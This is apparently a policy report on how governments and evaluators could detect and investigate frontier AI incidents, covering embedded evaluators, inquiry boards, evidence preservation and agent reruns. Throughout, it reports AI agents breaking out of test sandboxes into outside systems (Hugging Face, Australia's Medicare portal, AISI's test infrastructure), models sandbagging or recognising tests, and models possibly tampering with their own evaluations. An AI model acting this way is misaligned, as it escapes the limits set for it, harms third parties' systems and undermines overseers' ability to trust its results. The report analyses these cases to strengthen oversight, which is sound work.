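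Much of the evidence about models that hide their abilities has come from their written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, therefore recommends that developers keep this reasoning readable. It also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software that tested them. This practice could let a misaligned model tamper with its own results, a weakness that network logs don't have.

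One of AISI's own cases shows the value of ordinary security records. During a faulty hacking test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI has a separate monitor to find cheating in its tests, but treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may miss some attempts.

Evaluations are still indispensable because logs can't show an ability that nobody has used. Taking over a simulated network shows that a model can do so, but failure or good behavior in a test is much weaker evidence that the risk is absent. A warning list should therefore use test results to issue warnings but not to withdraw them.

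The gap is widest for loss of control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra also argues that auditors would have little to verify until companies publish the evidence behind their judgements.

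### Evaluators inside the companies

If external tests are weak and incidents are rare, someone has to look for early signs of risk inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it.

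In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that METR had started and that Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

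| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models undermine attempts to align or control them, in training, tests and internal use | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Internal tools, equipment and office space | Within agreed limits, with pre-approved staff contacts | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past records |
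| Publication | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

The details about METR come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those about Apollo Research and Transluce come from their own announcements, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

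OpenAI's version is narrower. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the promise made by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

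METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how the publication limits work in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list what was missing, so readers know how much was withheld but have to take the conclusions on trust.

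That is still better than the older terms. METR warned after an earlier evaluation that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What embedded evaluators can make up for

Embedded evaluators can find things that no victim would report, such as a blocked escape, an ignored alert or a test that models have learned to recognise. The Hugging Face breach is a fair test of this idea. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. An evaluator with Apollo's brief, which covers internal use, might have found them and asked why the tests were continuing. Transluce would probably have missed them, because it studies alignment tests and the breach came out of a hacking test. It also could not have published results about one of the two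 models involved, because that was an internal research model. Its unredacted findings do, however, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Six people reading records for a few months may find precursors to a catastrophe, but they won't learn how often a precursor leads to one, because nobody has seen the whole sequence. They also can't see what happens to open-weight models, or at developers that haven't given them access.

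Evaluators are also short of resources and have become targets for attackers. Computing costs and the pace of releases were already straining testers in July, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information and treats both events as near misses. Evaluators who hold several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

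The largest gap in these arrangements, as a warning system, is their reliance on published reports. A report that appears weeks after the work ends, following a company's review, is useful for accountability but too late for a warning. The pilots' published terms provide for raising concerns with company executives and OpenAI's board committee, but none of the terms described here require evaluators to alert a government.

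Each agreement could fix this by adding a clause that requires evaluators to notify a named official within 24 hours of seeing an indicator cross its threshold, and to include the evidence. The company could redact only the version published later. The official could keep trade secrets confidential, as cyber agencies do with victims' reports. Companies might respond by narrowing what evaluators can see, so the law would have to guarantee evaluators' access.

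## Investigating serious incidents

After a serious incident, governments want to know why it happened and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Incident reports rarely answer either question, because companies file them within days, while still repairing the damage, and can describe only what they see on their own side. An inquiry takes months. Investigators question people at every organisation involved and publish an account of the causes.

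In May 2021 ransomware forced the HSE, Ireland's public health service, to shut down its computer systems. An incident report that week could have given the date, the type of attack and the hospitals affected. The HSE then commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate, and published the findings in December. An employee had opened a malicious spreadsheet eight weeks before the shutdown. Antivirus software on that computer detected the attackers' tools at the end of March, but was set to monitor them rather than block them. Several hospitals noticed suspicious activity in the last few days before the shutdown, but the HSE had no senior manager in charge of cyber security to connect these warnings.

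Any hospital could use the findings of the HSE investigation to check its own antivirus settings, and the Irish government could later ask whether the HSE had filled the job that the investigation found missing. A hundred separate ransomware reports would not have allowed either check.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried to make such inquiries routine. President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 called for review boards modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. DHS, CISA's parent department, set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 with 15 members, about half of them officials and the rest from the private sector.

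The board published three reviews. The first, in July 2022, covered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second, in August 2023, explained how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, broke into well-defended companies, partly by intercepting login codes sent by text message. It advised companies to stop relying on such codes.

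The third review, published in April 2024, had the most effect. It covered a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers forged their logins with a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and had no alarm for old keys still in use. It judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The State Department caught the hackers because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own rule for searching them.

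One finding is especially relevant to AI developers. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It later realised it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Without an outside inquiry, the unsupported explanation could have stood much longer. The board couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key either.

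In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress for every issue the board had raised. The company had started a large security programme five months before the review came out, so the review can't explain all of these changes.

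### How the board came apart

The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide might not have. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to write the board into law and give it limited subpoena power. In January 2024 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's "enduring questions", *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), but Congress did not pass the legislation.

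Members from industry brought expertise and conflicts of interest. The deputy chair was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, and she had to stay out of the Microsoft review. This problem would be worse on a board for frontier AI, because few people understand these agents well without having worked for a developer or an evaluator.

The board was also exposed to politics. Biden's order required it to begin with the Russian intrusion into federal agencies through SolarWinds, a software supplier, but DHS assigned it the Log4j vulnerability instead, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. In January 2025, as President Trump took office, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone companies, and never published its findings. Because the board was created by executive order,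 DHS could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

A law would give more protection, though not completely. The NTSB is established by statute, but Trump still removed one of its members in May 2025. The board continued to investigate accidents.

### Who has examined the AI incidents

Developers have investigated most of the 2026 incidents themselves, sometimes with outside evaluators they let in. Johnson (2026) notes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies control the scope, terms and time frames of this outside work. For example, the METR and Redwood analysis of the Hugging Face breach stopped before the week in which OpenAI discovered its own involvement. The Australian government conducted a rapid review of the Medicare case, but it focused on OpenAI's disclosure and officials' response.

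The developers' own reports are better than this suggests. OpenAI published its account, which covered the alerts it had mishandled, about six weeks after the breach, whereas the board took almost eight months to report on Microsoft. Speed matters when other developers are running similar tests.

A developer can investigate only itself. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests run by Irregular, and Irregular and the developers still disagree about who was responsible for what. An inquiry with access to all three contracts, the network settings and the messages between the companies could probably settle the disagreement. It could also find out whether Irregular's other customers had the same problem.

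Politicians disagree about whether this calls for new law. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 2 December, House Democrats promised to start investigating AI companies in January. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the committee that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the sandboxes and supervised the runs, and that existing law can hold those people responsible. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, doubted the value of a rule that takes two or three years to write, because the technology will have changed by then.

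Both points are reasonable and strengthen the case for inquiries. Somebody has to find out which human decisions mattered, and an inquiry can do that without predicting the next generation of models. Prosecutors may never bring the facts into court, because the main American hacking law requires intent and in many of these cases nobody asked the agent to break in.

### Britain's amendment

Britain is seeking a legal power. On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" developing AI to assess its risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister also wanted serious AI incidents to be "properly reviewed" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health,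 energy and drinking water. The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation are to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

The powers appear wide. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, Smith (2026) writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests, and sanction them if they refused. If an energy company used a model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier.

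Smith objects that the government added the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament probably one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, and it is stronger because the details are left to secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject as a whole. Smith also fears that Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, will get them later. The piece cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures show that developers do hold products back, but they predate the clause, so they can't show its effect. A power that applied only after a serious incident would give most developers little reason to stay away, but as Smith describes it, this power isn't limited in that way.

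The clause has other weaknesses as an investigation power. The same government would both inspect and punish developers, which discourages them from being candid. The clause may also miss important events. The takeover inside OpenAI's own network on 5 July affected no British essential service, so it would probably fall outside the law.

Enforcement against an American company is uncertain too. The Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing the newest models, as Muncaster reports, and AISI kept its access only after weeks of talks with developers and the US government. If that government can stop a developer from giving AISI a model to test, it can probably stop the developer from giving the model to a British inquiry.

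On 16 November, before the bill had become law, a House of Lords committee criticised it for setting too few security standards. A major vote was due eight days later (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). After the bill passes, the government will still have to consult and write the secondary legislation before anyone can rely on the details.

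### Two American bills

Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault. It could examine near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, so it could investigate a shared evaluator.

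That answers most of the complaints about the old board, but the main gap is in scope. Johnson reports that the board would review hacks by agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, and whether its site counts as critical infrastructure is debatable. The Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government. The two best-known cases of 2026 could therefore fall outside the board's main task unless it took them up as supply-chain problems.

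In November, during a run of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Having one board cover both subjects makes sense because investigators often can't tell at first whether an attacker, an AI agent or an ordinary mistake caused an outage.

If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. House Democrats have promised new rules for AI companies from January, which may help Markey's version.

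| | Cyber Safety Review Board | British clause, as Smith describes it | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Parliament and secondary legislation | Act of Congress |
| Getting evidence | Voluntary | Inspections and compulsory tests | Subpoenas |
| Reach | Significant cyber incidents, chosen by DHS | AI companies worldwide if they supply covered services | Agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses |
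| Punishment | None | Sanctions for not complying | None, and no finding of fault |

### Keeping the evidence

Air crash investigators have the wreckage and the flight recorders, but the evidence in an AI incident can disappear through ordinary work. Engineers patch the sandbox, a newer version replaces the model, and logs expire. An investigator who arrives a month later may find that the company has fixed the problem and can no longer show what it was.

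| What to keep | Why an inquiry needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | Another version may behave differently |
| The agent's instructions, tools, passwords and the software that ran it | The same model may do something else with other tools |
| A copy of the test environment, including its network rules | Faults vanish when somebody repairs them |
| The safeguards switched on at the time, and their alerts | Developers turn some of them off for tests |
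| Every action, all written reasoning and messages between agents | These show the order of events and what the model had worked out |
| Staff messages and decisions about the run | They show who knew, and why the run continued |

A duty to preserve evidence that starts only when an incident is discovered would come too late on its own. OpenAI documented the Medicare access about 54 days after it happened, and under a 30-day limit on logs, the relevant logs would already have been deleted. India's 180-day rule for ordinary system logs would have been long enough.

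Because model versions are large and a stolen copy would be dangerous, the developer could keep the sealed copy and send the authority only a fingerprint calculated from the file. Investigators could then work on the developer's premises and check that they were examining the model that ran. Narayan has promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify claims about how AI systems operate. Hardware records of which model was running, and when, would be harder for a developer to alter than its own logs.

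### Running the agent again

Investigators who have the exact model and set-up can put the same agent back in the same situation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a human pilot. They need to interpret the results carefully, because the agent can act differently on each run.

Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system in one run out of every 200. If investigators repeat the test 100 times, there is a 61% chance that they will never see a break-in (0.995^100). They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A developer that reports it could not reproduce the behaviour after a few dozen attempts has therefore shown very little, and the original log remains the better evidence.

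Repeated runs are more useful for testing causes. Suppose investigators restart an agent 200 times from the moment it recognised that its target was real, and it carries on in 60 runs. They then remove the false statement in its instructions that it has no internet access, and it carries on in 20 of another 200. The rate falls from 30% to 10%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 12 to 28 percentage points. The statement was probably part of the cause, but the agent sometimes carried on without it, so correcting the instructions would not be enough. Anthropic's incidents in the spring raise the same question of whether correcting the instructions would be enough.

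Investigators who rerun an incident can't restore all the original conditions, since outside websites will have changed. A full rerun could be very expensive if many agents worked together for days, and the model may recognise it as a test. The model's written reasoning needs the same caution as a witness statement, since a model can leave things out. Reruns also need a stronger sandbox than the one that failed.

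### A minimum design

The NTSB would be a better starting point for an AI incident investigation board than the Cyber Safety Review Board, because it has legal powers and has long followed up on its own recommendations.

Fixed criteria should trigger a decision, so that ministers can't quietly pass over an awkward case as DHS did with SolarWinds. A grade of 3 or above for either harm or control, the two scales suggested earlier, could oblige investigators to open an inquiry within 14 days or publish their reasons for declining. Several incidents linked to one supplier should have the same effect, whatever their grades. If there are hundreds of escapes, most should end with a short explanation rather than an inquiry, since the old board managed only three reviews in three years.

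The investigators also need the power to demand logs, model versions, contracts and interviews from developers, evaluators and cloud providers, and to order them to preserve evidence on the first day. Aviation has a workable rule for incidents that cross borders. The country where a crash happened leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. Under it, Australia would have led the Medicare portal inquiry, with American officials taking part. The developer's engineers should also help, as aircraft makers' engineers do in NTSB inquiries, but they should not control the conclusions.

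An inquiry into a serious AI incident should leave punishment to other bodies. American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes people more willing to talk to investigators. An AI inquiry's report and interviews could be protected in the same way. As with reports under CIRCIA, the protection should not extend to the incident itself, so regulators and victims could still demand the original logs from the developer.

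International aviation rules ask for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. A year is too long for frontier AI, so six months would be a better target, and investigators should be able to issue urgent warnings at any time. The company should be able to correct factual errors and request redactions, but the investigators should decide what to redact and mark each redaction. They can explain the cause without publishing a working method of attack.

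Each recommendation then needs a named recipient and a deadline. The US transportation department has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, and the NTSB publishes whether it finds the response acceptable. Nobody had to respond to the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations. A recommendation also needs a test of whether the recipient has carried it out. "Improve monitoring of agents" has no such test, but an authority could check "detect nine out of ten simulated break-ins by 1 June" by running the simulations itself.

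## Choosing the institution that runs the system

An investigation board can stay small and wait for serious cases. The other tasks need an organisation that can respond at night, employs people who understand the models and survives a change of government. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies in their sample that govern general-purpose AI have mandates older than the technology. Most governments will therefore extend an existing office rather than build a new one, and the way that office already works will affect who is willing to talk to it.

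### Adviser, supervisor and coordinator

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives it information that victims lack. According to its annual review for 2024, it sent organisations 542 tailored notifications about incidents affecting them, up from 258 the year before. Some of the leads came from industry partners rather than secret sources. A similar service would be valuable for frontier AI, since most of the organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 noticed nothing. The NCSC also cannot fine anyone, so a company's lawyers have less reason to stop the security team from contacting it.

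The drawback is that an intelligence agency has its own uses for security weaknesses. Since 2018 GCHQ has published its process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its operations. A model that is very good at hacking raises the same conflict, because the agency judging its danger might also want to use it. Academics and foreign developers may also be reluctant to send unpublished results to an intelligence agency.

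The BSI can act publicly in ways that would be harder for an adviser. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it used a statutory power to warn against Kaspersky's antivirus software, and the German courts upheld the warning. It also supervises thousands of firms and can fine them. But it answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and domestic intelligence, and its president has little protection from dismissal. In October 2022 the minister removed the president, Arne Schönbohm, days after a satirical television programme alleged that an association he co-founded had links to Russian intelligence. The ministry's inquiry later found no grounds for disciplinary action. If the head of an AI monitor could be removed as easily, they might hesitate to embarrass a company the government liked.

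CISA has neither GCHQ's sources nor the BSI's powers over private firms. It depends on people who know whom to call, so it is unusually sensitive to staff losses.

### What happened to CISA

Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, had left CISA by mid-2025, according to press reports cited in an August letter from Democratic members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that David Stern, the driving force behind the agency's ransomware notifications, is among those who have left. Such notifications depend on tip-offs from people who often trust an individual more than an agency.

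The White House has twice asked Congress for further cuts to CISA. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) reports that the 2026 request would have reduced funded positions from about 3,732 to 2,649 and the budget by nearly $500 million. The 2027 request would remove nearly 900 more positions, but the size of the budget cut is unclear. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) gives a headline figure of $707 million, but its totals, which fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, imply roughly $500 million. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found only about $360 million in the budget's appendix. The targets included external engagement, which is most of a coordinator's job.

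CISA has been recruiting at the same time. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was about to bring in roughly 250 people in September. In June, when CISA had about 2,200 employees, the homeland security secretary gave a target of about 2,800, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* (2026). If these figures are right, the new recruits would still leave CISA about 350 short.

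These cuts show the risk of relying on voluntary reporting to monitor AI. A legal duty to report would keep reports coming after staff were dismissed, although the remaining staff might not have time to read them. Under a voluntary arrangement, the reports can stop as well.

### Getting people to report to a body that can punish

A body that runs a reporting system will receive fewer reports if it punishes people for what they report, and may receive none if it can't compel anyone to report. Denmark addressed both problems in aviation. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution and exposure in the press. A new law made it an offence not to report, kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. The national air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports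 of aircraft passing too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, presumably because controllers had not been reporting most of them.

The effect may be weaker for AI developers, which are companies with lawyers and investors, than for controllers, who are individuals afraid of losing their jobs. Still, the Danish law shows that a government can penalise failure to report without penalising those who do report.

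Britain gets part of the same effect by using two bodies. Under a 2023 agreement, the NCSC does not share what a victim tells it with the data protection regulator unless the victim consents, and the regulator takes cooperation with the NCSC into account when it sets fines. In March 2025 the regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack, down from a provisional £6.09 million. It cited the company's engagement with the NCSC and the police as one reason for the reduction.

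An AI version would put a confidential reporting desk beside a separate regulator with power to demand records. The desk could share only the arrival time of each report with the regulator. The regulator could then punish a developer that had failed to report, using the developer's own logs as evidence, without reading what others had reported. The desk would still have to warn anyone whose system an AI agent had entered, and developers should know that before they report.

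California has something close to this by accident. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that SB 53 requires, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties. But the law lets the office pass reports to other state agencies, so developers can't rely on it for the kind of confidentiality the Danish system offers.

### Who does what for AI now

| Body | Where it sits | Work a monitor would need | Power over developers |
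|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Tests models before release and writes guidance | None; developers volunteer |
| NSA | US War Department | Decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered" | None under the order that gave it this job |
| AISI | British government | Tests models and measures how well people can oversee them | None; developers grant access |
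| EU AI Office | European Commission | Receives reports of serious incidents and supervises general-purpose models | The Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | State government | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk | None of its own; the Attorney General enforces |

New York will add another in January, an office inside its financial regulator.

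The table shows that knowledge and power mostly belong to different institutions. CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, but no law requires anyone to send it incident reports. California's office receives them and runs a 24-hour warning centre, but its experience is in wildfires and earthquakes. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body that evaluates AI in the jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

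The EU AI Office comes closest to combining the two, but legal power is of little use without staff. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister recalled that Britain's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Few governments could assemble that many quickly, which is a good reason not to start a rival institution.

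### The American access framework

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to give the government an early look at strong models without new legislation. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an archive copy of the order, shows how the process should work:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
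3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to the legal forum Just Security, any such system would have required authority under an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

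Industry influenced the terms. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed signing the stricter draft after industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, objected.

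On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, showing that the government could restrict a model without licensing powers. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a possible preview of how the order would work. Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5 from all users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a jailbreak report from Amazon, and objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and builds its own models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and a broad release followed only after officials approved it in July.

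The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the timing supports this claim, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its products is unlikely to refuse a request. Conner (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The Many Open Questions*, but Adam Conner wrote both pieces, so they count as one opinion.

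The administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could see the government's approach before legislating. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) also criticised the secrecy. Officials may be hiding the benchmark because a developer who knew the test could train a model to fail it. That doesn't explain why the rules on who gets access, for how long and with what right of appeal are also secret.

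Even a well-run version would leave a monitor with large gaps. The benchmark covers hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify. Open models fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and in practice Chinese developers do too. The 30 days come before a release, so they would not cover a model that is never released. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model.

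### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House has also asked developers to monitor themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, the companies and an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

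| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in basic standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, so they directly address the summer's break-ins. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company also chooses the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. After Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that its auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from checking its accounts. Congress then created a board to inspect financial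 auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the firms they audit, but nobody yet inspects AI auditors.

Testing paid for by the company can work if the government supervises it. From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined its equipment. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC reported publicly every year, and an accounting firm checked that Huawei wasn't steering the work. In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could offer only limited assurance. The accord could copy the public annual report and the independent chair at little cost.

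### Developers as experts, suppliers and suspects

A frontier AI monitor would watch perhaps half a dozen companies. If one of them stopped cooperating, the monitor would lose a large part of its information, and every developer knows this. The companies also employ most of the people who understand the models, so a monitor that refused to hire from them would be independent but would lack expertise. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist.

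Governments are also customers of AI developers. Britain is extending two pilots in which frontier models helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That is probably a good use of the models, but a finding against a developer could then disrupt the government's own defences. A government can also be in a dispute with a developer. The Pentagon has been fighting Anthropic in court since February and has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". A negative finding about Anthropic from a body near the White House would look like revenge to many readers, even if the evidence were good.

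Cyber agencies have a similar dependence. Much of what they know comes from security firms that sell them products, and some of those firms also make the software that attackers break into. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given in April, Jarvis (2026) called on AI companies to work with government. According to Computer Weekly, the minister also warned that Britain would not secure the central pillars of the state just by buying "off-the-shelf vendor solutions".

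The problem is milder in cybersecurity for two reasons. First, hundreds of security firms gain customers by finding what competitors missed, so an agency can check one firm against another. AI developers would also gain from exposing each other, but they can't see each other's logs. Second, a security firm is seldom the source of the attack it describes.

Some rules would limit the monitor's dependence on developers, though none would remove it. A levy set by law would be safer than fees for each test, since a developer could not cut the monitor's income after a bad result. Staff hired from a developer could stay off its cases for two years. The monitor could publish every request it makes for access and the developer's answer. This rule needs no legislation and would probably reduce the dependence most, because outsiders usually can't tell at present whether a developer refused a test or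 nobody asked for one.

The monitor also needs protection from ministers. The James Madison Institute argues that any power to block models would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it, and events in June 2026 make that argument hard to dismiss. This is a reason to keep the power to block releases separate from the body that collects evidence, and to let courts review how that power is used.

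### Cooperation between states

Agents cross borders easily, but the bodies that would report them have unequal access to each other and to the models.

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a rare joint statement on advanced AI and cyber risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the statement told organisations to cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. The summary does not mention agents that act without instructions, which became public a month later. The statement named no models. The American ban on foreigners using Fable 5 had begun ten days earlier and would last another eight, so the alliance issued its shared warning while one member was denying that model to the other four.

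The EU has a more regular arrangement under NIS2, which connects national response teams in a network with ENISA as its secretariat. If an incident affects other member states, the country that received the report must inform them and ENISA. Each country also sends ENISA an anonymised summary of significant incidents and near misses every three months. An AI version could use the same form and timetable. The existing international network of AI institutes works on measuring and evaluating models, which helps members compare results, but it doesn't notify countries of incidents such as an agent entering Australia's Medicare portal.

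The British government plans to restrict international sharing of information under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper. Companies may report more freely if they know who can receive their secrets. But the list leaves out Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore. If a British monitor learned that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's systems in Osaka, it would need some other legal route to warn the hospital. An exception for warnings to victims would solve this without allowing the rest of the report to be shared.

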